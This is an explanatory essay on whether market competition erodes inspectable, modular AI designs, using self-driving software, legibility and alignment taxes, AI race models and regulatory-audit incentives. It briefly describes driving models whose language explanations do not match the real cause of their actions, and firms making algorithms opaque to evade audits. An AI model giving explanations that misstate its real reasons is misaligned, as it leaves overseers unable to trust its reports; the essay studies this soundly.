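# Does market competition erode inspectable, modular AI architectures?

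## Modular and end-to-end driving software, and the cost of being inspectable

Self-driving software turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. For more than two decades, most developers built it as a modular stack, a chain of separate programs that each did a defined job and passed the results to the next through an interface people could read. By 2024 and 2025, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), the industry had turned decisively towards neural networks trained as a whole on recorded driving. Some companies gave up their readable interfaces, while others kept a few. Driving has therefore become a test case for whether AI systems that people can check part by part survive competition when being checkable raises costs or reduces performance.

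### One scene, two kinds of software

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h, about 11 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. Nebot and Berrio Perez divide the classical stack into six stages, and an engineer could read something at the end of each (the figures below are invented for the example):

- **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, record the street. The engineer can replay the images and the cloud of distance points.
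- **Localisation.** Software matches the readings to a map and gives the car's position and heading in its lane.
- **Perception.** The readings become a list of objects. One entry is a stationary van. Another is a pedestrian, 20 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right of the car's path, moving left at 1.5 metres a second.
- **Prediction.** The software projects each object's movement over the next few seconds. The pedestrian will enter the car's path in about 0.7 seconds.
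- **Planning.** The software picks a trajectory, here braking at 4 metres per second squared and stopping after about 15 metres.
- **Control.** The trajectory becomes brake pressure and a steering angle.

Suppose the car brakes late for a pedestrian. An engineer can trace the fault by checking each module's output in the log. If the object list had no pedestrian in it for the first half second, perception failed. If the pedestrian was on the list but the forecast had her waiting at the kerb, prediction failed. If the forecast was right but the planned trajectory still didn't slow down, planning failed. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey of the field, says a main attraction of pipelines is that their clear intermediate representations help engineers pinpoint the root cause of an error.

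The object list also discards information. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) notes that a perception module typically outputs only a box and a class label for each object, leaving out the surrounding context. The pedestrian's feet may have been visible under the van before she appeared, but the list has no field for them. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Free road beside parked vehicles looks much the same to a perception module on a motorway as it does next to a school that has just let out, but only near the school should the car expect children to run between the vehicles. Engineers can add a field for schools, then one for school holidays, and so on. Perception errors also affect planning, because the planner cannot check the list against the images.

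A monolithic network takes the same sensor readings and produces a driving action, without requiring a human-readable interface in between. ALVINN, an early example built in 1989, fed a 30-by-32 grid of camera values and an 8-by-32 grid of laser distances into 29 hidden units, which connected to 46 output units that mostly encoded how sharply to turn. No part of it was specifically designed to represent road edges or pedestrians. Kapse describes ALVINN as an early success at following roads.

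Modern networks are much larger, but the engineer investigating the late braking is in the same position. She has the images that went in, the action that came out, and the arrays of numbers in between. Some of those numbers probably respond to the pedestrian, and may even respond to the feet under the van, but nobody assigned them that role. She has no log entry to read, but she can edit the pedestrian out of the recording, run it again and see whether the action changes, which gives her evidence about what mattered.

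Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a raw steering or throttle command is hard to constrain or interpret, while a planned trajectory can be checked for collisions, comfort and the limits of the drivable road. A monolithic network that outputs a trajectory is therefore readable at one point, its output. Engineers can add a validation layer there, a separate component that checks the proposed action before the car carries it out.

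### What end-to-end training does

In everyday use, people often say "end-to-end" to mean the monolithic network just described. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses it roughly that way in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, describing a system in which all the pixels go into one large piece of machine learning and steering comes out. The narrower technical meaning concerns how developers train a system.

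Take a stack with only two learned parts. Perception turns the sensor input x into intermediate information z = f(x; θ), and planning turns that into an action a = g(z; φ), where θ and φ are the adjustable numbers inside each part. With separate training, people label what z should be (a box here, a pedestrian there), and developers adjust θ until perception reproduces the labels. They adjust φ in a second exercise. With end-to-end training there is a single error L, the gap between the action a and the action that a good driver took in the recording, and developers adjust both parts to shrink it. The chain rule of calculus gives the correction for perception:

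∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

The middle factor measures how much the action would change if the intermediate information changed. Training can therefore add details that affect the driving to z, such as feet under a van, even if no label mentions them. It does not reinforce details that never affect the driving, however carefully someone could have labelled them. Developers cannot simply train an old stack this way because a hand-written "if this, then that" rule usually has no useful slope for the correction to pass through.

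The equation doesn't require f and g to merge into one network. Dragomir Anguelov, who leads AI research at the robotaxi company Waymo, says "end-to-end" names a training strategy, not an architecture. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," he said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. On the podcast Practical AI, he called modularity and end-to-end training "orthogonal concepts," meaning that a company can choose whether to have modules separately from whether to train them together. Guan and colleagues, who surveyed the research literature, agree and complain that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded. Many of the systems they class as end-to-end contain object lists, maps or occupancy grids. So when a company announces that it has "gone end-to-end," we can't tell from that how much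 of the product's internal workings an engineer can still inspect.

### Four designs

Combining the two choices, and separating hand-written rules from those learned from data, gives four designs that differ in what engineers can do with the parts.

| Design | What engineers can read | What they can test alone | What they can replace alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded modules | Every interface and the rules inside each module | Every module | Any module, if the new one keeps the interface |
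| Separately learned modules | Every interface, but not the inside of the networks | Every module, against its own labels | Any module, with checks on how later modules handle its errors |
| Jointly trained modules | Whatever the designers kept readable | Modules with a readable output | Seldom, without retraining the neighbouring modules |
| Monolithic network | Sensor input and final action | Only the whole | Only the whole |

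With hand-coded modules, programmers write the rules and choose the fields that pass between modules. In Understanding AI's example, the fields for a nearby vehicle might be its type, its speed and whether a turn signal is on. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) credits modular pipelines with predictable behaviour inside their established capabilities. Its example is Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles run by an American military agency. Fixed interfaces also reduce later safety work. Ullrich and colleagues explain that engineers can secure one service on its own and update it without securing the whole system again, provided the new version meets its specification.

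Systems built from separately learned modules replace hand-written rules with neural networks but keep the same interfaces between modules. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, a set of conference slides, presents this as the typical industry solution, with bounding boxes, waypoints and a trajectory as the outputs. The slides list independent development teams as the benefit and severe accumulation of errors as the drawback. The problem is partly that each team tries to improve its own score. Guan and colleagues observe that a detection score may be only weakly related to good planning. A detector that misses a distant parked car can score about the same as one that misses a pedestrian beside a van.

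Joint training keeps the division of labour between modules but uses the final driving error to adjust all of them. The standard research example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues built around the planning task in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). Its modules pass each other "queries", which are lists of learned numbers, instead of the boxes an older stack would pass. The paper's 2022 preprint argues that queries carry a wider view of the scene and so soften errors from earlier stages. A person can still look at the results of UniAD's detection, tracking and mapping modules, but the queries passed towards the planner are not meant for people to read.

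This design is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. The German supplier Bosch keeps blocks for perception, fusion and planning, and its mobility technology chief, Mathias Pillin, told a 2025 conference in Vienna that the interfaces between them adapt during training. This is attractive for performance but worrying for inspection, since an adapted interface may no longer carry the information its name suggests. Yoshida reports that Pillin had no clear answer when an audience member asked how interpretable Bosch's interfaces are. Guan and colleagues distinguish two uses of readable outputs, such as occupancy maps, that product diagrams rarely separate. Developers may use an output only as a training aid and remove it before the car goes on the road, or they may keep it visible while the car drives. Only the second use helps with debugging and monitoring in service, and it can slow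 the system down. Modules are also hard to replace, because a planner trained on one perception module's internal representation can't be expected to work with another's. Waymo's current system, which has modules that its engineers can test separately, belongs in this group.

*A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) notes that in a monolithic network, the parts that extract features cannot be cleanly separated from the parts that control the car. Ullrich and colleagues think that the lack of validation and interpretability layers makes existing safety concerns worse. Koopman wants a middle layer that people could "wiretap". Adding such a layer to a monolithic network, and keeping it in use, would make the network a jointly trained modular system, so the border between the last two designs is less firm than marketing on either side implies.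 Guan and colleagues would drop the contrast and ask where a system needs stable interfaces for safety, debugging and evaluation.

### What "inspectable" can mean

People who call a driving system inspectable may have any of four properties in mind, and a system can have one without the others.

*Readable intermediate outputs* are the boxes, forecasts and trajectories that an engineer can look at. A system that produces them may not use them to decide how to drive. Guan and colleagues warn that joint training allows shortcuts, where a model relies on the car's own speed or route instructions and underuses the camera images. The display could show a box around a pedestrian while the planner brakes, or fails to brake, for some other reason.

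*Testable parts* are modules that engineers can examine alone. If engineers know which objects are in a recorded scene, they can check whether the perception module found them all, without running the rest of the car. But in newer planners, prediction and planning influence each other, because a pedestrian's actions depend partly on the car's. Ullrich and colleagues argue that checking module by module reaches its limits in such loops, because every value that crosses an interface can be within its permitted range while the loop still produces bad driving.

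*Traceable faults* are failures that an engineer can trace to a cause. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs AI at Tesla, said the company's old modular approach was "so much easier to debug". He was explaining why Tesla had abandoned it, so he had little reason to flatter it. Mauricio Muñoz of the research institute AI Sweden told Yoshida that locating a fault in an end-to-end system is "just short of impossible". That seems too strong for jointly trained modules whose outputs people can still read, though Guan and colleagues agree that unified models can be harder to debug than modular stacks.

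*Explanations that match the real cause* have become an issue now that some driving models also produce language. Such a model might write that it is slowing for a pedestrian when it is actually responding to the brake lights of the car in front. Guan and colleagues list this mismatch among the risks of language-based driving. This is the easiest of the four properties to fake, because a fluent sentence is easy to generate and a passenger can't check it.

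### The legibility tax

A legibility tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to keep a system inspectable by people. In driving, an object list that leaves out a pedestrian's posture may reduce performance. Developers also pay staff to label objects and programmers to write the code that joins modules together. Koopman says that end-to-end learning lets companies cut both expenses.

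The term "legibility tax" comes from work on language models. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, an OpenAI study, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it for the accuracy a model lost when its training also required solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker checker could verify. They credited the idea to Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), although the phrase does not appear there. Leike's essay deals with the broader burden of making an AI system behave as intended, which it divides into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Leike proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to recover it. If the better-behaved model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the tax is 100 per cent. He thought even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a competitive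 market.

Kirchner and colleagues used "legibility" to mean that a reader can tell whether a mathematics answer is correct. They separated this from explainability, an account of how the model reached the answer, so the term needs some care when applied to cars. The size of the legibility tax also depends on the method. Kirchner and colleagues conceded that their estimate might be too pessimistic, because they had made the same text serve as both the model's working and its proof. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in checkable form. Accuracy was 56.9 per cent, against 57.0 for the solver alone, but the test was small and no human readers judged the results. Even if the result holds up, the rewritten solution need not show how the first model got its answer. The driving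 equivalent would be a separate program that draws correct boxes on a screen beside a network that never uses them. It would sacrifice little performance, but it wouldn't help anyone find out why the car braked late.

### Who answers for a mistake

How much a company gains from keeping its driving software inspectable depends on who has to catch the software's errors. The industry numbers its levels of automation from 0 to 5, and Levels 2 and 4 matter here. Driver assistance, or Level 2, can steer, brake and change lanes, but a human must supervise it at all times. Nebot and Berrio Perez say the newest of these products, sometimes sold as "L2++", can complete a whole city trip while the driver watches and stands ready to take over. The driver remains responsible. Driverless operation, or Level 4, works only within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, but within them no human has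 to watch the road. Nebot and Berrio Perez place Waymo's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, at this level.

If the Level 2 car fails to brake for the pedestrian, the driver must answer for it first, because the driver should have been looking. In the Level 4 car, the passenger may have been asleep and did nothing wrong, so the company that built or runs the system must answer for it, though legal liability varies from place to place. Ullrich and colleagues point out that some errors are acceptable in a sign-recognition system that only informs a driver. Once AI components control a highly automated car, however, its makers must ensure either that no errors occur or that a monitoring component detects them and steps in. A Level 4 operator therefore has a stronger reason than a Level 2 seller to pay for parts that it can test, as long as testing them makes the whole car easier to prove safe.

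## Economic arguments for and against the survival of inspectable designs

A company that answers for its own crashes has a reason to pay for parts it can test, but it will compare the benefit with the price. Let t be the legibility tax, b the benefit to the company of being able to inspect its system, and e the benefit to everybody else. Here are invented figures for one robotaxi over one year:

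- **t = $1,000.** The company spends $800 on labelling, interface code and extra computing. It also loses $200 of profit on riders who switch to a rival whose cars drive a little more smoothly.
- **b = $700.** Quicker debugging saves $450, quicker approval to enter new cities is worth $150, and payouts after crashes fall by $100.
- **e = $600.** Pedestrians and other drivers avoid $400 of harm because engineers find faults sooner. The rival earns the $200 from the riders who switched.

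The company is $300 better off without the readable parts, so it drops them. Society is $300 worse off, because b + e is $1,300 and the tax, t, was $1,000. In general, a company drops the readable parts when b is below t, and society loses from this when t is below b + e. If the labelling and computing had cost $1,300 instead of $800, t would have been $1,500, and dropping the readable parts would have been better for society too. The disappearance of an inspectable design therefore does not prove that the market has failed.

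### What modules are worth to their maker

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, made the classic case for building things in parts. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten pieces and joins those in tens, which makes 111 small assemblies per watch, so a phone call costs him only the group in his hands. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a piece, Tempus completes 44 watches per million attempts, while Hora completes nine in ten of his small assemblies. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (Counting the pieces each man should expect to fit gives nearer 2,000, which hardly rescues Tempus.)

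Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" when the pieces within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours the cubicles in any one room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building. After a few days the temperature has evened out across the whole building. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

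In driving software, an object list does the same job as that thermometer. The list is enough if the planner needs only a summary of the scene, such as positions and speeds. If the right action depends on a pedestrian's feet visible under a van, perception and planning are too tightly coupled for the list to be enough, and the detail it leaves out adds to t. Simon thought that complex systems without a decomposable structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding".

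Herbert Simon's watchmaker argument for modularity is weaker for neural networks than for watches. In his parable, Hora outcompetes a rival watchmaker by building from stable subassemblies, so an interruption destroys only the one he is working on. Developers don't need modules for this purpose because they can save a half-trained network and resume training later. Training might still produce parts that interact weakly, but nothing guarantees that those parts would match concepts an engineer could check, such as "pedestrian" or "lane".

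Modularity has another benefit after the first version is finished. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) treated each module as carrying a financial option, the right but not the obligation to replace its design with a better one. What they call "hidden" modules can change without affecting the rest of the system, as long as they follow the "design rules" set by the visible modules. In a driving stack, the format of the object list would be a design rule, and the perception network's internals would be hidden.

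Suppose a car's software stack has four modules and engineers write a new version of each. Each new version changes the car's quality score by a random amount that follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Keeping the better version of each module gains about 0.4 points per module on average, or 1.6 points in total. If a company must accept or reject all four changes together, the total change has a standard deviation of 2 points (the square root of four), and keeping the better stack gains only 0.8 points on average. The modular design therefore gains twice as much from the same engineering work. With m modules, it gains √m times as much, provided that the modules' effects are independent and add up.

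Clark and Baldwin found that an option on a module is worth more when the module has more room for improvement, when experiments on it are cheap, and when changing it affects little else in the system. They value the whole system by adding up the values of the modules' options and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. For driving, that cost should include the value of any performance lost because of the interfaces between modules.

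Developers can also try several versions at once. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* writes Q(k) for the expected best result of k parallel attempts. On the same bell curve, Q(2) is about 0.56 points and Q(10) about 1.54. The calculation assumes that developers can rank the results afterwards, so they have a commercial reason to keep parts they can test. They have less reason to keep interfaces people can read, because a company could plug ten perception networks into the same simulated car, count the collisions and keep the best network without anyone understanding what it passes to the planner.

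### Why integrated designs may win

The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that the better architecture depends on how well existing products meet customers' needs. Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman (2002) concluded in *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability* that making components in-house helps a company most where existing products perform worse than customers want. Where products do more than customers need, in-house production tends to be a disadvantage, and specialised suppliers often take over.

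The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* illustrates this with desktop computers. In the 1980s Apple controlled its whole design and made machines that were easier to use and crashed less. By the 1990s machines built from standard parts and running Windows were good enough and became dominant. Apple later regained the advantage with phones and wearable devices because those products were new. *Modularity Theory* lists three conditions for a modular interface: engineers know which attributes matter, they can measure them, and no unpredictable dependencies cross the boundary. The object list has difficulty meeting the first and third conditions, since nobody can write down everything about a street that might matter to a planner.

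Christensen and his co-authors wrote about who makes the components, but one company can own every module of a modular stack, as Waymo does, so their theory applies to driving software only by analogy. The theory also does not specify who decides when a car is good enough. A driver-assistance customer may be content with a smooth commute, while a regulator judging a driverless car may want evidence about accidents that occur once in millions of kilometres. Industries also do not always return to modular designs. *The Power of Integrality* describes a company that made its product less modular and turned a competitive industry into a near-monopoly.

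In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton made a more sweeping case against designs based on human concepts. He argued that general methods that use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Chess researchers had tried to encode an understanding of the game, but massive search defeated the world champion in 1997. A similar shift happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features. Sutton argued that in each field, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress.

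Sutton named space, objects and "multiple agents" among the things researchers should stop building in, which is close to a description of what an object list contains. However, the essay compares only performance, so it is evidence that t grows over time but doesn't address b. A chess program harms nobody when it loses and needs no official approval before it plays. Sutton also conceded that using human knowledge and using more computation "need not run counter to each other", though he thought they usually do in practice. A jointly trained modular system is an attempt to combine human knowledge with more computation.

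### How large the tax is, and what a race does to it

The legibility tax is one kind of alignment tax, the burden that Leike's essay discussed. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who credited the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea. According to LessWrong's *alignment tax* page, developers might as well align a system if there is no tax, while a maximal tax makes an aligned system useless. Christiano suggested either finding the will to bear the tax or reducing it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) favours methods with a low tax because a high one gives future developers an incentive to leave their systems unaligned.

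Measurements suggest that the tax varies a good deal. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested models with and without a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On one set of tests, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On a different language test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reviews later studies in which alignment training lowered scores on reasoning tests and made answers less varied.

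*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) goes further and calls the tax a design choice that wider networks, better data and different architectures can reduce or remove. Part of its evidence is that negative correlations between benchmark scores turned positive in five model families after the researchers divided the scores by network width. This is weak support because dividing both scores by width can itself create a positive correlation. These papers also measured how much performance models lose by behaving well, not how much they lose by being inspectable. The monitorability tax on language models is a closer comparison for inspectability.

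Even a small tax might be fatal in a close race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, on these assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
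- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At enmity 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × enmity. The cut also adds a risk of δ in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

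s = μ / (n × enmity)

and if the right-hand side is above 1, every team chooses full safety. With μ and enmity both equal to 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that more information can increase the risk of disaster. In the two-team example, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners.

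The model assumes a trade-off between safety and speed, so we can't use it to test whether inspectability slows anyone down. It implies that the size of the tax matters, because a team gains little by skimping on precautions when μ is high. It also assumes that the winner takes everything, whereas several car companies can sell driving software in the same city for years.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that ends their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and mutual restraint is the only one when it is high. In between, either can occur. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond.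 So openness helps when teams can react to each other, although it is dangerous when they choose only once. Companies that release new software every few weeks look more like teams that can react. More rivals may still be harmful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

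### Competition, liability and approval in the robotaxi example

Returning to the robotaxi, each row below changes one condition and starts again from the first row.

| Condition | t | b | e | Company's choice | Society's gain from keeping legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000 | $700 | $600 | Drops it | $300 |
| Riders care more about a smooth ride | $1,400 | $700 | $1,000 | Drops it | $300 |
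| Riders leave when faults ground the cars | $1,000 | $1,050 | $250 | Keeps it | $300 |
| The company pays for all crash harm | $1,000 | $1,100 | $200 | Keeps it | $300 |
| Every company needs it for approval | $800 | $700 | $400 | Keeps it to stay in business | $300 |

The last column stays the same because each change only shifts money between the company and other people. In the second row, the company loses another $400 to smoother rivals, who gain the same amount. In the third, quick repairs bring in $350 that rivals would otherwise have earned. Stronger competition over quality can therefore help or hurt inspectable designs, depending on which kind of quality riders notice.

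Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled several firms that buy access to the same language model, and found that competition can increase their investment in safety. The firms pay for the accidents their chatbots cause, so extra safety training lowers a firm's costs and helps it take sales from competitors. They generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider of the underlying model may invest too little, because the firms don't pay it for all the benefit. Tsoy considered minor harms, not catastrophes, and assumed that extra safety data never makes the model less useful. The result might not hold if making a model inspectable does make it less useful (a legibility tax).

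Price competition can force a company to give up readable modules by shrinking the profit that covers their cost, even if none of its engineers change their minds about inspection. An operator earning $2,000 per car could keep the modules out of caution and absorb the $300 loss. If rivals drop theirs and cut fares until the operator earns only $200 per car, it can no longer afford to keep them.

Liability makes the company pay for harm to others. Here it moves $400 from e to b, which is enough for the company to keep the readable parts. If courts made the company pay for only half of that harm, b would be $900 and the company would still drop them. Readable logs may also help injured people prove their case, which makes the logs less attractive to a company that expects to lose in court.

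Under an approval rule, no rival can avoid the tax, so riders have none to switch to and t falls to $800. That is still more than b, so each company would cheat if it could. If it can't, it will comply as long as the car otherwise earns at least $100 a year, and leave the market if the car earns less. Whether the rule benefits society also depends on the accuracy of the cost estimate behind it. If the labelling and computing actually cost $1,300, the rule would make society $200 worse off.

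### When audits discourage explainability

Inspection by a regulator seems as though it should raise b, but it can lower it. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, modelled a firm whose algorithm may break the rules without the firm knowing. The firm chooses x, how explainable the algorithm is, and p, the probability that it complies. The regulator audits with probability m. The firm's expected cost is

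C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) · m · η(x) · F

C(x) is the cost of moving away from the algorithm's natural level of explainability, in either direction. Ψ is the cost of complying, which is lower when the firm understands its own algorithm. The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of a breach, the chance of an audit, the chance η(x) that the audit finds the breach, and the fine F. Explainability makes compliance cheaper, but it may also help the auditor find breaches.

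Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a breach, the regulator audits half of all firms, and the fine is $10,000. If auditors find a breach in an opaque algorithm 20 per cent of the time, the expected fine is $100. If they find it 60 per cent of the time in an explainable one, the expected fine is $300. Unless explainability saves at least $200 in compliance costs, the firm would rather be opaque even if explainability were free. (In the full model the firm would also adjust its compliance, and the regulator its audits.)

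Lambin and Raizonville proved that a firm facing audits invests in explainability only if doing so cuts compliance costs a lot and improves audits little. Otherwise, it makes its algorithm harder to understand than it would be without audits. If auditors can find nothing in the algorithm as it stands, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

Making firms disclose how explainable their algorithms are can reassure the regulator, who then audits explainable firms less. But a regulator looking for easy cases may audit them more, which penalizes them for being explainable. For cases where audits backfire, Lambin and Raizonville suggested either a minimum standard of explainability or no audits. They also thought that requiring firms to prove their innocence would strongly encourage explainability, though they did not model it. The published version, *From Black Box to Glass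 Box* (2025), keeps the main warning that audits may encourage black-box algorithms. The model has a single firm with fixed revenue, so a firm can have an incentive to hide how its algorithm works even without competition.

### Observations that would separate the theories

Tesla's and Wayve's adoption of end-to-end driving fits both Sutton's and Christensen's arguments, because both would expect integrated designs to do well while cars still drive worse than customers want. If Sutton is right, human-chosen interfaces will fall further behind as computing gets cheaper, but if Christensen is right, modules will return once driving is good enough, probably first in products for less demanding customers. Suppliers of separate perception or planning software would then win business from companies that build everything themselves.

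Clark and Baldwin's options have value only for companies that use them. A company that benefits from modularity should be updating its perception module one month and its planning module another, and testing several versions of a module against each other. If it retrains and approves the whole stack for every release, it gets little of that value, even if its architecture diagram shows separate modules.

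To see whether liability matters, we could compare driver assistance and driverless products that use similar technology, ideally from the same company. The t, b and e example implies that the driverless product should keep more testable parts. If both products lose these parts at the same rate, either the tax is too large for liability to offset or testable parts do little to prevent crashes.

The race model and Tsoy's model differ in what they predict when competition intensifies. In most versions of the race model, extra rivals lead teams to cut precautions, whereas firms in Tsoy's model spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole. Changes in safety staff, validation layers and testing time after a strong competitor enters a market would help test these predictions. If a company removed a readable output that cost it almost nothing, especially soon after regulators gained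 the power to inspect that output, this would support Lambin and Raizonville's explanation instead.

Most of these comparisons need an estimate of t. The cleanest estimate would come from training two driving systems on the same data with the same computing budget, one with a readable interface that the planner has to use and one without, and testing both in traffic that reacts to the car.

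## Companies that replaced modular driving software

Tesla and the British company Wayve have both explained why they prefer a single network, but neither supported its explanation with a matched comparison of that kind. The available evidence is release notes, conference talks and interviews by people who sell the product, so their praise for their own designs is weak evidence. Their concessions and the details they reveal in passing about how the systems work are better evidence.

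### Tesla's change, version by version

In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated version 12 of the company's driver assistance product, Full Self-Driving (FSD), on public roads. InsideEVs reported him saying that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code, including code for recognising roundabouts, and that version 12 had "basically none of that". Customers began to receive version 12 in January 2024. Tesla's release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, described a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of recorded clips, that replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code".

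The notes applied only to the "city-streets driving stack". On 31 October 2024, Tesla's AI team posted an update, reproduced by Teslarati, saying that end-to-end highway driving had reached about 50,000 customers with version 12.5.6.1. So for about nine months, a customer's car could switch architectures when it entered a highway.

A line count measures the hand-written rules that Tesla deleted, but it doesn't show what happened to the networks that used to produce the object list. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a conference talk, is clearer on this. It describes a system that takes in camera video and other sensor data and outputs the next action, without explicitly detecting vehicles or road boundaries as it once did. If that description is complete, the system is a monolithic network.

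Later versions moved more of the driving task inside the network:

- Version 13 went to a few cars at the end of November 2024 and, as Electrek (2024) reported, to customers with Tesla's newer computer in December. The notes in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla starts FSD v13 rollout to early access non-employees (Release Notes)* list 4.2 times as much data, five times as much training computation, and built-in parking and reversing. They also list a "redesigned controller". Some distinct control component may therefore have survived behind the network, though Tesla didn't explain what it was.
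- Version 14 took in navigation and routing so that the car could respond to blocked roads, according to the October 2025 notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.5* (2025). Nebot and Berrio Perez put the model at roughly 30 times the size of version 12 and add that it uses microphones to hear sirens. They also mention reports that it chooses among specialised sub-networks. If the reports are right, version 14 has parts, but training decided what each part does.
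- Version 14.3, in April 2026, had a rebuilt compiler and runtime, the software that turns the network into instructions for the car's chip. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) credits this with a 20 per cent faster reaction time.
- Version 15 began reaching customers on 21 November 2026. Its new vision encoder, the part that converts camera images into numbers for the rest of the network, also serves Tesla's robotaxis and its humanoid robot, according to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*. The driving network grew from about 1 billion to about 10 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, a figure that a Chinese news bulletin, 网通社's *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15* (2026), attributes to Elluswamy.

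Tesla still had to choose how the car should behave after it removed the rules. Elluswamy cited Tesla data showing that only 0.5 per cent of human drivers stop completely at stop signs, so a network that copies people will learn to roll through. Musk said regulators had insisted on full stops and Tesla had trained the system to make them, but at one stop sign in his demonstration of version 12 the car slowed down without halting. A programmer could presumably have changed the rule in version 11 and tested the new one, but Tesla now had to change the behaviour through its choice of training examples.

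### Elluswamy's case for a single network

Elluswamy first argues that human values are hard to write in code. For example, a car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard. Passengers find late braking uncomfortable and very early braking slow, and the right balance changes with speed and situation.

His main example is a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through the water or cross briefly into the oncoming lane. Suppose a hand-written planner adds up penalties and takes the path with the lowest total. If entering the oncoming lane adds 50 points and driving through a puddle adds 10 (both numbers are invented), the car always drives through the puddle, even when the road is visibly empty for half a kilometre. If a programmer raises the puddle penalty to 60, the car swerves around the puddle even on a blind bend. The lane penalty therefore has to vary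 with how far the car can see, and the puddle penalty with depth and speed, and each new condition can interfere with the others. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) called the puddle decision a "tiny trolley problem", after the philosophers' puzzle about choosing between two harms. He added that an oncoming lane that looks empty isn't necessarily safe to enter, because something may be blocking the view.

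The second argument is that the interface between perception and planning, which Elluswamy called "very ill-defined", can lose critical information. Perception's uncertainty is also hard to pass to planning. He showed one car waiting for a straggling chicken to finish crossing the road and another backing up and going around geese that were standing still. The cue was how the birds moved their legs, and he joked in 2026 that a modular stack would need "a chicken leg detector" to pick it up.

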